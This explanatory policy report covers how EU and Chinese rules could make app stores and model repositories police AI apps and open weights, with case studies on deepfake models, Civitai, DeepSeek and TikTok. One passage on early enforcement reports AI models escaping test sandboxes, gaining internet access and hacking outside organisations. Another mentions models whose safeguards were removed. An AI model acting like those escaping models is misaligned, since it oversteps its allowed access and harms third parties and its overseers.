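Three EU laws could give an app store duties concerning AI products, but none requires the store to check whether a provider has notified the Commission about a general-purpose model.

The AI Act itself has rules for distributors, which are companies in the supply chain, other than the provider or importer, that make an AI system available in the EU. An app store might count as one, though it could argue that it only carries other companies' products. Under Article 24, a distributor must check that a high-risk AI system, such as software that ranks job applicants, has a CE marking (the mark on products that meet EU requirements), a declaration of conformity and instructions before supplying it. The distributor must also confirm that the provider has given its name and address and has a quality management system.

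These rules apply only to high-risk systems, so they do not cover models or ordinary chatbots. Providers must register many high-risk systems in a public EU database, but Article 24 does not require distributors to check for an entry there. A European store could therefore follow the article and still list an unregistered high-risk system, as long as the system's other papers were in order. The duties do not apply yet, because the EU's Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products such as medical devices.

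The second law is the Digital Services Act, which covers online intermediaries. Anyone can send a store a notice that an app is illegal. If the notice is clear enough for a careful store to recognise that the app is illegal without a detailed legal examination, the store has to act quickly or it may become liable. The Act keeps the e-Commerce Directive's ban on imposing general monitoring duties on intermediaries.

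This procedure works much better for some violations than for others. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has banned the supply of AI systems intended to make realistic intimate images of people without their consent, as well as systems that foreseeably do so and lack reasonable safeguards. A notice about a "nudify" app can include a screenshot, and a store employee can test the claim with a made-up photograph. A notice about a missing notification would have to show that the model's training used more than 10^25 operations and that the provider had not told the Commission. A member of the public would rarely know either fact, and a store could not learn them by opening the app.

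The Digital Services Act also requires platforms on which consumers buy from traders to make reasonable efforts to check official databases at random for any products they offer that authorities have identified as illegal. This is the closest EU rule to China's filing-number check, but it would miss a model unknown to the Commission because it covers only products already found to be illegal.

The AI Act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. An app store could check apps against this list, but a model's absence would be weak evidence that its provider had failed to notify the Commission, because the model may be too small to require notification. A missing registration number is stronger evidence in China, where nearly every public chatbot needs one. An EU store that refused every app with an unlisted model would mostly shut out small developers who had done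 nothing wrong.

The third law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019), which governs market surveillance, the inspection of products after they go on sale. Article 7 requires online services to cooperate with authorities, on request and in specific cases, to remove or reduce the risk from a product they offer. Under Article 14, if there is no other effective way to eliminate a serious risk, an authority can require that content referring to the product be removed from a website or app. If that fails, the authority can require online services to restrict access to the site or app.

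An authority could use these powers to have a dangerous AI app removed from a store, but the store would act only after the authority had found the problem itself and contacted the store. The regulation defines a serious risk as one that needs rapid intervention because of how likely and how severe the harm is, so a late notification alone would not qualify.

The Omnibus gave the AI Office the same powers over AI systems that a provider builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, with exceptions for areas such as medical devices and law enforcement. National authorities normally remain responsible for systems built on another firm's model, such as a homework helper that uses Qwen. The AI Office can now inspect the provider's premises and, as a last resort, have an app removed from a store. But these powers enforce the rules on AI systems, and notification is a rule on models, so the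 AI Office would probably have to use Articles 91 to 93 and 101 against a provider that had only failed to notify.

A European app store may still ask developers which model they use. Apple already has a form for this in China and could extend it to Europe, but that would be Apple's own policy.

### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's powers over providers of general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026, but they do not yet cover every model. Since 2 August 2025, providers have had to follow the rules for models placed on the market from that date. For older models, they generally have until 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Two chatbots in the same store may therefore run on equally capable models, with only one model subject to enforcement.

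Providers can show they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed it, X signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta did not sign. The Commission has said it will concentrate on whether signatories follow the code, while other companies can expect more requests for information. This saves work for the Commission and signatories, but the AI Office could miss a breach by a signatory it trusts too much.

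The office has limited staff. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 employees, including 34 in the regulation and compliance team and 38 in the AI safety team. The Commission asked for 38 more staff in the EU's 2027 budget. The Omnibus added to the office's workload by making it responsible for many AI systems as well as models. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a non-profit that campaigned for early use of the new powers, argued that the office should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. A team of this size could realistically do that, but not check hundreds of thousands of apps.

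Politics may also slow enforcement. In July 2026 the Commission announced an €890 million fine against Google under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. Soares reported that President Trump responded that the EU was "robbing" US firms and would pay a high price. Most of the providers the AI Office would want to examine are also American.

The first known cases concern Anthropic and OpenAI. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had gained internet access during tests and attacked three organisations. The Commission asked both companies for information in October. According to KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic*, the Commission sent each company two requests and received the replies on 24 November.

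The Commission plans to open formal proceedings against Anthropic and OpenAI in December but could delay the decision until January, according to people who spoke to Bloomberg for *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. The Commission's spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

Both cases, as reported, concern whether the companies managed the risks of models they were testing, not a missed notification or an app that should not have been in a store. The Act has exemptions for research. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said that the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. That standard is looser than the Act's definition of placing on the market, because using a model to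 hack a company does not supply the model to that company. The Commission would have a stronger legal argument under Article 55, which, KultureGeek notes, requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce the risks of developing them.

The Commission's cases under the Digital Services Act give some idea of how long it takes to fine a provider. Christoph writes that it opened proceedings against X within months of the rules applying to the largest platforms in August 2023, and then against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta, but fined none of them in the first year. If the Commission fined Anthropic or OpenAI before the end of 2027, it would be moving faster than it did in those cases.

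## Controlling downloads of model weights

Deleting published weights from a repository does not remove the copies that people have already downloaded, and anyone with a copy can run the model and pass it on without the developer. Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* therefore argues that withdrawing an open model after release would have no practical effect. That is true for people who have a copy or know where to find one, but deletion can still make the weights harder for others to find.

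People who hold the weights can also change them. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that users can easily switch off content filters published alongside a model. Some users also retrain models to remove their safeguards, and thousands of text models altered this way are already in circulation. A provider can correct a dangerous fault in a hosted model for every user at once, but no one can do that for copies that strangers run on their own machines.

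How far a model spreads depends partly on its size. The large Qwen3.8 model has 2.4 trillion parameters, so its weights take up about 2.4 terabytes at one byte per parameter. Few people can run it at home, and a regulator could probably identify many of the companies that can. But people can make and use small image models on a good home computer, and a regulator has little chance of finding everyone who does.

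### What a repository can check

A repository could refuse any model without a registration number. Hugging Face already gives each model a documentation page, called a model card, with a header that software can read, so adding a field for the number would be easy. Deciding who must fill it in would be harder, because many uploads are altered copies of other models. Qwen alone is the base for roughly 40% of new derivative models on Hugging Face, according to The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*. A Chinese filing number identifies a service, not a particular set of weights, so anyone who uploaded an altered Qwen could copy Alibaba's number. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes that uploaders disclose which models theirs descends from. This would help honest uploaders choose the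 right number, but would not prevent someone from deliberately using a wrong one.

Verifying the uploader's identity would make bans more effective, because a banned user could not easily open another account. The site would have to pay for the checks and store identity documents, and some legitimate developers would leave rather than give up their anonymity. Verification on one site also would not stop someone else from uploading the same file to another site.

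A hosting site can gate a model by requiring users to log in, accept a licence, give contact details or wait for approval before they download it. When Meta released its Llama 2 models in 2023, Hugging Face gave access only to email addresses on a list that Meta supplied. Such lists take work to maintain and delay honest users. On most gated models nobody verified the contact details, and Gorwa and Veale thought this might amount to "friction theatre". Even a strict gate fails if one approved user shares the file. Meta limited its first LLaMA model to researchers, but it soon appeared on BitTorrent, a network where users' computers send files directly to one another, so no central host can delete them.

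Blocking downloads from a particular country is easy, since a site can estimate a visitor's location from their IP address. It suits material that is illegal in one country and lawful elsewhere. But users can get around the block with a VPN, and one person inside the country can put a copy on a local site for everyone else.

A repository can also compare uploads with files it has already banned. Software calculates a short code, or hash, from the contents of each file and looks for the same code on a list. The check takes little computing power, and several sites could share one list. But it detects only exact copies. Saving a model in another file format or with less precise numbers produces a different hash, even though the model behaves almost the same. A site could instead compare how models behave, but it would have to run each one and might block lawful models that resemble a banned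 one.

The last option is to wait for complaints. Hugging Face's public list contained only ten takedown requests in November 2023, but complaints about models can be hard to judge. Gorwa and Veale suggest standard "evidence packs" that would set out what a complainant has to show. Deleting a model may not end access to it, even on the same site. In 2024 Civitai, a site for image models, launched a private storage feature that let users keep models the site had deleted.

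Human review of every upload would catch more, but it would take a lot of labor. Hugging Face had over 1.2 million models by the end of 2024. Spending ten minutes on each, which is not long enough to test a model properly, would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working full time for a year.

### How Hugging Face and GitHub have used these powers

Hugging Face had no content policy to guide its first well-known removal of a model. In 2022 the researcher Yannic Kilcher uploaded a language model he had trained on more than 130 million posts from a section of the forum 4chan known for hateful posts. Hugging Face's chief executive first proposed keeping the model online with more warnings and without the demo that let visitors try it. Staff eventually blocked access completely. One employee explained that they could not find a licence or gate that would ensure people used the model only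 for research.

The site later adopted a detailed policy, which also let it remove models that broke their own licences. In 2023 it used this rule against a model that made China's leader, Xi Jinping, appear to sing, because the licence of a project on which the model was based prohibited political use. Gorwa and Veale object to a host enforcing whatever conditions a developer writes. A registration rule would be clearer, but could have a similar effect on satire. If an international repository required a Chinese filing number from everyone, officials in Beijing could keep a model from users in countries where it was lawful.

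GitHub, a site for sharing software, removed copies of the undressing program DeepNude in 2019, after the program's creator had withdrawn it. Gorwa and Veale still found several copycat versions on GitHub in autumn 2023.

More recent investigations suggest that Hugging Face still relies heavily on outsiders to find violations. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* described one user who had uploaded more than a dozen tools for making fake nudes of political figures. The site's policy prohibits such tools. The site had removed some or all of the material after similar reports in 2025, but most of the users Transformer had identified still appeared to have accounts.

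Hugging Face has more difficulty with models that can do harm but have other uses. In July 2026 it hosted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed, according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In October it took down one that its maker had advertised for cyberattacks, but left others with similar descriptions online. Its policy prohibits models designed for attacks, which may not cover a model that answers every question, but that does not explain why it removed one model advertised for attacks and kept others.

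Hugging Face has more control over Spaces than over downloaded files. Spaces let visitors use a model in their browser, and because the models run on the company's computers, it can switch them off. AI Forensics, the non-profit that found the disguised apps described earlier, tested the nine most popular image-editing Spaces in June 2026 with an AI-generated picture of a woman. Seven produced a topless version on request, and only 3% of all the Spaces it audited moderated their output, according to Engadget's *Hugging Face reportedly plagued with AI models generating adult deepfakes* (2026). So some of the harmful use came from services that the company could have closed.

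### The Oxford study of deepfake models

*Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025), a study from the Oxford Internet Institute, measured how many models for imitating real people were available to download. The researchers first collected every model on Civitai that its uploader had tagged "Celebrity". These 34,439 models had been downloaded 14.9 million times since November 2022. Civitai received almost 2,400 more in December 2024 alone.

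About 80% of the models were LoRAs, small add-on files that teach an existing image model something new, in this case a person's face. Some uploaders said they needed only 20 photographs. According to one tutorial, training took 15 minutes on a computer with a 24-gigabyte graphics card. Not all the people depicted were famous, and one had fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

For the second part, Hawkins and colleagues examined variants of two popular families of image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux, on Civitai and Hugging Face. They left out rarely used models and labelled the remaining 15,349 by hand, based on their names and descriptions.

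| Model family | Deepfake models on Hugging Face | Deepfake models on Civitai |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion | 11 of 3,872 (0.3%) | 799 of 7,119 (11%) |
| Flux | 186 of 1,286 (14%) | 1,085 of 3,072 (35%) |

Around 96% of these deepfake models depicted women. The researchers did not generate any images, for ethical reasons, so they could not say how many of the models could make nudes. Many carried tags such as "sexy", but fewer than 1% of the Celebrity models were tagged "nude" or "nsfw". Civitai prohibited sexual images of real people, so uploaders had a reason to avoid those words. The number of users may also be lower than the download total, since one person may download dozens of models.

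According to the third part, Hugging Face prohibited content published without the consent of the people it represented. Civitai's rules applied mainly to the pictures on its pages, so an uploader could offer a model of an actress as long as the sample images showed her clothed. Civitai therefore hosted most of these models without clearly breaking its own policy.

Banning users could have made a difference, because only 2,804 had posted Celebrity models and one of them had posted 975. Civitai also said it had blocked 400 attempts to upload models intended for child sexual abuse material. Hawkins and colleagues took this as evidence that a site can enforce a rule when it looks for violations itself.

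### What happened when Civitai lost its card payments

Civitai changed its policy a few months later, under pressure from its payment processors. In April 2025 it banned several kinds of sexual content, made material showing real people harder to find and stopped creators earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. It lost its card processor anyway, and from 23 May users could no longer buy credits or start memberships by card, as 404 Media's *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* reported.

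That month Civitai also banned all models designed to imitate real people. It blamed payment processors and new laws in the United States and Europe, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. A competing site, Tensor.Art, temporarily restricted pornographic and celebrity models under the same pressure. Payment firms could influence the rules of both sites because the sites wanted to charge customers and needed the firms to process the payments.

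Users had started saving the files before the ban. *Monet* (Wang, Xu and Lin, 2026) found that large numbers of models moved from Civitai to an archive called CivArchive on 24 April 2025, the day after Civitai tightened its rules. CivArchive keeps descriptions of models and links to copies on other sites, but does not store the weights itself. It publishes no content policy.

Other users organised a campaign to reupload the banned models. More than 5,000 ended up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That is about 15% of the Celebrity models that the Oxford researchers had counted on Civitai, though the counts are from different dates. The ban may therefore have made most of these models harder for casual visitors to find, while leaving thousands on a better-known site.

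*From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026) examined the sexual image models that people shared on 4chan and found that 98.7% of the links led to a single archive site. The original host had deleted 63% of the models on that site at least once, but people could still download them through other links. The study concludes that repositories should concentrate on stopping harmful models before publication. Because so many links led to one archive, intervening there would probably also be useful, at least until users found another.

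Wang and colleagues looked for such copies more widely. They searched eight repositories for 99 words related to prohibited uses and had an AI model classify the results from their descriptions. They classed 23,947 models as harmful, counting versions and copies separately. A model qualified if any of seven sites restricted its advertised use, so the total includes ordinary pornography and copyrighted characters. About 41% of the models had copies on other sites, made by the repositories themselves, and 12% remained available after the original site had banned them.

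Both studies started with models that people could still find, which excluded any that had disappeared completely, so the 63% and the 12% don't measure how often removals fail. Wang and colleagues also found some evidence that checks at upload work. Some developers described their models using words that stricter sites block, to stop other people from uploading copies there.

### Whether Chinese filing covers a release of weights

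Publishing weights in China probably does not require a filing unless the developer also offers a service. The Interim Measures cover only services offered to the public, and weights produce no content until someone runs them. It is less clear whether the Measures cover a repository that lets visitors try a model in the browser, as Hugging Face Spaces does.

The duty on app stores does not fill this gap, because it covers platforms that distribute apps, and a set of weights is not an app.

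The CAC nevertheless included open models in its April 2026 campaign. HK01's *網信辦開展為期4個月專項行動 重點整治AI應用亂象 嚴打假信息* lists inadequate safety management of open-source models last among the first phase's seven targets. The CAC stressed that all generative AI *services* had to file or register, which fits the narrower reading of the rules.

By July the authorities had taken down nine open-source datasets that broke the rules, according to the CAC statement published by Xinhua. Datasets are used to train models, so their removal does not show that the CAC requires a filing for weights. The statement contained no separate figure for open models and did not identify the datasets or what was wrong with them.

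Other parts of the government have encouraged open releases. In 2025 Shanghai's economy and informatisation commission invited applications from open-source AI sites and projects. A site needed the ordinary registration number that Chinese websites carry and at least 10,000 registered developers, or 1,000 in a specialist field. China's standards body has since begun drafting rules for how developers release and reuse open models, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

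In October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed regulating weights more directly, as exports. Companies would need a licence before transferring certain advanced AI technologies abroad. Until the final list takes effect, they must register such exports in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026). The duty includes licensing Chinese technology to foreigners, so it could cover a public licence that lets anyone in the world use a model. However, ChinaTalk notes that the meaning of "export" is less clear for AI models than for physical goods.

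The thresholds in China's draft export controls include two trillion parameters, 10^26 training operations and a place among the world's ten best models, according to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026). The controls would not cover APIs, websites or mobile apps. The filing system covers almost the opposite, since it applies to public services but not to model files.

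The large Qwen3.8 model is above the parameter threshold, but open-source technology already in the public domain would be exempt, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). A larger successor could need a licence before release. The government has promised simpler procedures for open-source exports, including automatic licences, so the rule might give officials a record of releases without stopping many of them.

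### What EU law requires of uploaders and hosts

Article 53 of the EU AI Act exempts developers of open-source models without systemic risk from only two of a provider's duties. They do not have to write technical documentation for the authorities or give information to companies that build on the model.

A model that is free to download qualifies for the exemption only if its licence allows people to use, change and share it, and its developer publishes the weights and information about its architecture and use. Some popular licences are more restrictive. Meta's Llama 2 licence, for example, did not let people use the model to improve other language models, which might disqualify the model.

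Most people who upload altered models have fewer duties. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if the change takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fifteen minutes of training on a home computer uses far less. The Act's rules for model providers therefore do not apply to the makers of most of the LoRAs in the Oxford study, although laws on intimate images may.

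The host's position is less settled. Gorwa and Veale found no role in the AI Act that clearly fits a repository, because it neither develops nor uses the models it hosts. Treating it as a distributor would conflict with the rules that protect hosts from liability for what their users upload. Under the Digital Services Act, the strictest duties apply only to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. GitHub reported 11 to 12 million in 2023, and Hugging Face was probably smaller.

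Smaller hosts must still act on a sufficiently clear notice of illegal content. Gorwa and Veale doubt that a notice would be clear enough if the host needed a scientific analysis to verify it, as it might for a claim about what a model can do. The ban on nudification tools that took effect in December 2026 should make some cases easier. It covers AI systems, so it applies more clearly to a Space that undresses people in uploaded photographs than to a LoRA file, which is only one component of such a system.

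### The case for leaving open releases alone, and the case for checking them

Hugging Face itself benefited from an open model in July 2026. When it tried to analyse the break-in by OpenAI's models, the safeguards on leading American models blocked the work. The company instead used GLM 5.2, a Chinese model it could run itself, according to Straight Arrow News' *Nvidia creates AI security alliance after OpenAI hack. But OpenAI isn’t invited*. GLM 5.2's licence required no registration and set no limits on use.

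Open models also protect users from losing access. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign access to two new models, one of which stayed unavailable to most users abroad for almost three weeks, according to The National Law Review. Nobody could have suspended access to a model that customers had already downloaded. Governments also rely on open models. Singapore's main national language model is built on Qwen, and Japan's Rakuten AI 3.0, which received public funding, is built on DeepSeek V3. A registration check at upload would mostly burden students, researchers and hobbyists, who publish the great majority of models and have no compliance staff.

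The argument for checks is that open weights offer a way around every control described so far. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a later model in the family that helped Hugging Face, and found that it exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate test with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves, but that offering ready-made versions to everyone was a different matter.

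A check before release makes more sense for the largest models than for all uploads. Few companies can train one, regulators know who they are, and the developer has the only copies until publication. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes how auditors can examine the model at that stage and how the developer can release it to gradually larger groups. Removing harmful material from the training data can also be ten times more effective against later tampering than safeguards added after training, though the model may lose some useful abilities. A registration number would add little protection by itself, but an authority could refuse to issue one until the developer had completed such tests.

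Enforcing such a rule would still depend on where the developer was. If China required a licence for large open models and the United States did not, people in China could download an American model from abroad, and the Chinese authorities would have no developer in their jurisdiction to fine.

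## What users do when an AI app is removed or blocked

When an AI app is removed, people who already have it may keep it, open the same chatbot in a browser or switch to a rival. A count of removed apps therefore shows how active a regulator has been, but not how many people stopped using the service.

In 2025, data protection authorities in South Korea, Italy and Germany tried to restrict DeepSeek's chatbot, whose app had become popular worldwide that January. They objected to its handling of personal data, not a missing registration, but their cases show what happens to usage when a government acts through app stores.

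### South Korea suspends downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission inspected DeepSeek soon after the app arrived and recommended that the company suspend it. DeepSeek accepted, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Existing Users Advised Not to Enter Personal Information*, so the suspension was formally voluntary. The newspaper reported that new downloads stopped at 6 p.m. on Saturday 15 February, until the service complied with the Personal Information Protection Act.

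DeepSeek's app disappeared from the Korean versions of Apple's and Google's app stores. People who had installed it could keep using it, and the chatbot still worked on computers, according to the Associated Press' *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025).

Use of the app had already fallen sharply by then. DeepSeek's daily users fell 61% in a week, from 191,556 on 28 January to 74,688 on 4 February, according to Mobile Index estimates reported in The Asia Business Daily's *With Government and Companies Spreading 'Deepfake Alert'... User Numbers Plummet*. New installations fell 88%, from 171,257 a day to 20,452. The newspaper attributed the decline to warnings from ministries and companies, but many people may have tried the app once out of curiosity. In China, where the app remained available, monthly downloads later fell by more than 72% from their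 average in the first quarter of 2025, according to the newspaper's *DeepSeek in China Plummets to 3% Usage Rate*.

The suspension lasted 72 days. If Koreans had kept installing the app at the 4 February rate, the suspension would have prevented almost 1.5 million installations. The rate was falling quickly, so the true number was probably much smaller, and some of the people who couldn't install the app could have used the website.

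ChatGPT probably gained some people who would otherwise have tried DeepSeek, but its user counts can't show how many. Its daily users in South Korea rose from 760,766 on 16 February to 855,979 two days later. The Asia Business Daily's *"Untrustworthy DeepSeek" Ban Spreads... "Trust Only ChatGPT" Gains Reflective Benefits* attributes this rise to the download ban. But 16 February was a Sunday, and people who use a chatbot for work or study would have returned to it on Monday anyway. The increase of about 95,000 was also larger than DeepSeek's daily audience on 4 February, and DeepSeek's existing users still had the app. ChatGPT was already growing before the suspension, from 1.8 million weekly users at the end of January to 2.1 million in mid-February.

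The suspension seems to have worked better as pressure on the company. The commission found that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to Volcano, a ByteDance subsidiary, and had transferred data abroad without consent. DeepSeek then published a Korean privacy policy and let users refuse to have their input used for training. The app returned to both stores on 28 April, according to The Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*.

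DeepSeek could decide when to resume downloads, and it resumed them before the commission had confirmed that Volcano had deleted the prompts. The commission kept some control afterwards because its correction recommendations count as an order if a company accepts them within ten days, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days. The Asia Business Daily reported that the commission planned at least two checks.

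### Italy's order and the open website

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek for information on 28 January 2025. The company replied the next day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that EU data protection law did not apply to it, and that it had removed its app from the Italian stores.

On 30 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, found that the DeepSeek app was gone from both app stores, but the website still worked and registered users could log in. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), its *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025) ordered DeepSeek to immediately stop processing the data of people in Italy. Among other failings, DeepSeek had not appointed a representative in the EU and had not properly explained what it did with users' data. Disobeying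 the order can lead to administrative fines and a criminal penalty.

Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* reports that DeepSeek only partly complied. Installed apps and the website continued to work, and the Garante was looking for other ways to block the service.

The website was still open ten months later, when officials from Italy's competition authority, AGCM (2025), chatted with DeepSeek on 10 December 2025 and recorded the answers as evidence. The authority had begun a separate case because DeepSeek did not warn users clearly enough that its chatbot could make things up. On 16 December it accepted the company's promises, including a permanent warning in Italian and Italian terms of use for visitors with Italian IP addresses.

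The promise about IP addresses weakens any argument that DeepSeek could not comply with the Garante's order. If DeepSeek can recognise Italian visitors well enough to show them different terms, it can also block them. Some would get around the block with a VPN, but DeepSeek would still have closed its most convenient open channel in Italy.

### Berlin's notice to Apple and Google

In Germany, Apple and Google kept DeepSeek's app in their stores. Berlin's data protection commissioner concluded that DeepSeek was sending users' data to China without the protection that Article 46(1) of the GDPR requires. On 6 May 2025, the commissioner asked the company to stop the transfers, make them lawful or withdraw its app from the German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, so on 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content under Article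 16 of the Digital Services Act.

Both companies refused to block it, according to *Jahresbericht 2025*, the annual report of the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection. The commissioner announced a complaint under the stores' internal procedure (Article 20). If that failed, the commissioner might use an out-of-court settlement procedure (Article 21), whose result would not bind the stores.

This kind of notice suits the dispute poorly because a store is only required to act on clear violations, and here it would have to decide whether Chinese law and DeepSeek's contracts protect Germans' data as well as EU law does. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that such notices could make Apple and Google judge complex privacy cases, and that an app could be treated as illegal in one EU country and lawful in another. However, DeepSeek has no office in the EU, so the commissioner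 had few other ways to put pressure on it.

*Apple und Google verweigern DeepSeek-Sperre* asks whether Apple applies a double standard, since it has often removed apps quickly when Chinese authorities objected. Part of the difference is legal. Chinese rules require the store to check AI apps and act on violations, while the Berlin notice only required Apple to consider a request.

| | South Korea | Italy | Germany |
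|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Personal Information Protection Act | GDPR, through an order to DeepSeek | GDPR, through a notice to the stores under the Digital Services Act |
| App stores | No downloads from 15 February to 28 April 2025 | DeepSeek withdrew the app at the end of January 2025 | Apple and Google refused to block the app |
| Website and installed copies | Kept working | Kept working | Unaffected |
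| Change in use | App use fell by 61% before the suspension | Unknown | Unknown, but the stores removed nothing |
| Last known position | App back in the stores after changes to its privacy policy | Chatbot still available in December 2025 | Commissioner planned a complaint against the refusal |

### TikTok and a penalty for every user

American law puts far more pressure on stores. The Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which Congress passed in 2024 with TikTok as its main target, forbids app stores to distribute or update certain foreign-controlled apps and forbids hosting companies to support them. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for each US user who accesses, maintains or updates the app as a result of the violation. A store that supplied such an app to 10 million US users would risk a $50 billion penalty, too large to treat as a cost of doing business,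 unlike the flat fine described earlier.

When the ban took effect on 19 January 2025, Apple removed TikTok and ByteDance's other apps, and Google removed TikTok. Apple told users they could no longer download or update the apps, in a notice quoted in Briefly's *Apple Blocks US Users From Downloading ByteDance's Chinese Apps*. TikTok had switched off its own service the night before, but restored it within a day, after Donald Trump promised to delay enforcement. Apple and Google did not restore TikTok to their stores until 13 February, after the Justice Department assured them they would not face penalties.

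For more than three weeks, two cautious app stores kept TikTok out while people who already had the app could open it as usual. The stores obeyed the law even though President Trump did not want to enforce it. The law had much less effect on existing users because the companies that hosted the service were willing to rely on Trump's promise sooner.

People in the United States used to be able to install ByteDance's Chinese apps with an App Store account registered in China. Apple has blocked this since late January 2026, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly geoblocking downloads and updates of ByteDance-owned apps in the US* (2026), which cites an investigation by Wired. The blocked apps include Doubao, ByteDance's AI chatbot, according to iThinkDifferent's *Apple blocks ByteDance Chinese apps for US iPhone users*. TikTok, CapCut and Lemon8 stayed in the American store under a deal that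 month in which a group of investors took over TikTok's US business.

Apple now checks where the phone is as well as where its owner registered the account, so a foreign account is no longer an easy way around a national ban. China or any other government could ask for the same check. It also affects Chinese users who are in the United States, whom Congress probably did not have in mind. They cannot update their ByteDance apps, according to heise online's *ByteDance apps from China blocked in US Apple Store*.

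The Korean suspension did not affect installed copies, but blocking updates gradually does. An app without updates continues to run at first, but it misses security fixes and may stop working when the provider changes its servers. A regulator that wants to end existing use through a store will achieve more by blocking updates, though this leaves people with less secure software in the meantime. Apple's check does not cover a chatbot's website.

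### When the website is blocked too

Italy's dispute over ChatGPT shows what happens when a provider closes its website as well. In spring 2023 the Garante acted against the chatbot, and OpenAI blocked Italian users. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) used data from other countries to estimate what would have happened in Italy without the ban. After the ban, Google searches about VPNs rose, as did the use of bridges, unlisted entry points to the anonymity network Tor that are harder for a website to recognise and block. Users' productivity recovered fairly quickly. The paper interprets these results as a sign that people looked for a way back to ChatGPT and found one after some initial effort.

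A follow-up by the same team, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), also found that the ban's effects faded towards the end of the study period, which ended on 7 April 2023, only one working week after the ban. People who searched for a VPN may not have managed to use one, and people use Tor for many purposes besides ChatGPT. The studies are fairly good evidence that motivated people adapted within days, but they do not show how many casual users gave up.

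Mainland China has had a much longer restriction, because OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT there. *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024) estimated how often scientists in computing, engineering and biomedicine used ChatGPT to write preprints, the papers they post online before formal review. Use was generally higher in countries where ChatGPT was prohibited than where it was allowed.

The paper looked for evidence that scientists in the prohibited countries needed more help with English, and so would have used ChatGPT even more without the restriction, but found none. It does not measure use among China's whole population. Scientists who publish internationally have a strong reason to want the tool, and many have the technical skill to get it. The evidence also comes from ChatGPT's early period. A Chinese student who only wants help with an essay can now use DeepSeek or Qwen legally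 and has less reason to look for ChatGPT.

People who do want a foreign service can pay for access. *Where there's a will there's a way* describes a market in approved accounts, foreign phone numbers and suitable IP addresses, as well as intermediaries who pass requests on to ChatGPT. Many people in China also pay for "airports", slang for subscriptions to proxy servers that get around the national firewall. The survey in *Understanding the "Airport" Censorship Circumvention Ecosystem in China* (2026) asked users how much they spend each month and how long a connection usually lasts before they have to replace it. For these users, the main effects of a block are added expense and repeated interruptions, which deter people with a passing interest in a chatbot more than those who need it every day.

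### Calculating what a block achieves

A regulator can estimate the effect of a block in two steps. For each channel *i*, let *s* be its share of the service's total use and *c* the fraction of that use that the block interrupts. Direct coverage is the sum over all channels:

*D* = *s*₁*c*₁ + *s*₂*c*₂ + *s*₃*c*₃ + …

Some interrupted users will then move to a channel that is still open. If their use is a share *M* of the original total, the share that actually stops is *D* − *M*.

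*M* should include only people who keep using the unregistered service. If someone switches from an unregistered chatbot to a registered one, the rule has worked as intended. Similarly, Koreans who switched from DeepSeek to ChatGPT would not count against the suspension unless ChatGPT had the same privacy faults.

Suppose an unregistered chatbot gets 60% of its use through its app, 30% through its website and 10% through other companies' products. All the numbers in this example are invented. While the website is open, 80% of users who lose access move there. Once the website is blocked as well, only 30% find another way in, such as a VPN.

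| Measure | Direct coverage (*D*) | Use that moves (*M*) | Use that stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores remove the app, but installed copies work, so only 10% of app use is interrupted | 6% | 4.8% | 1.2% |
| Stores also block updates until 90% of app use is interrupted | 54% | 43.2% | 10.8% |
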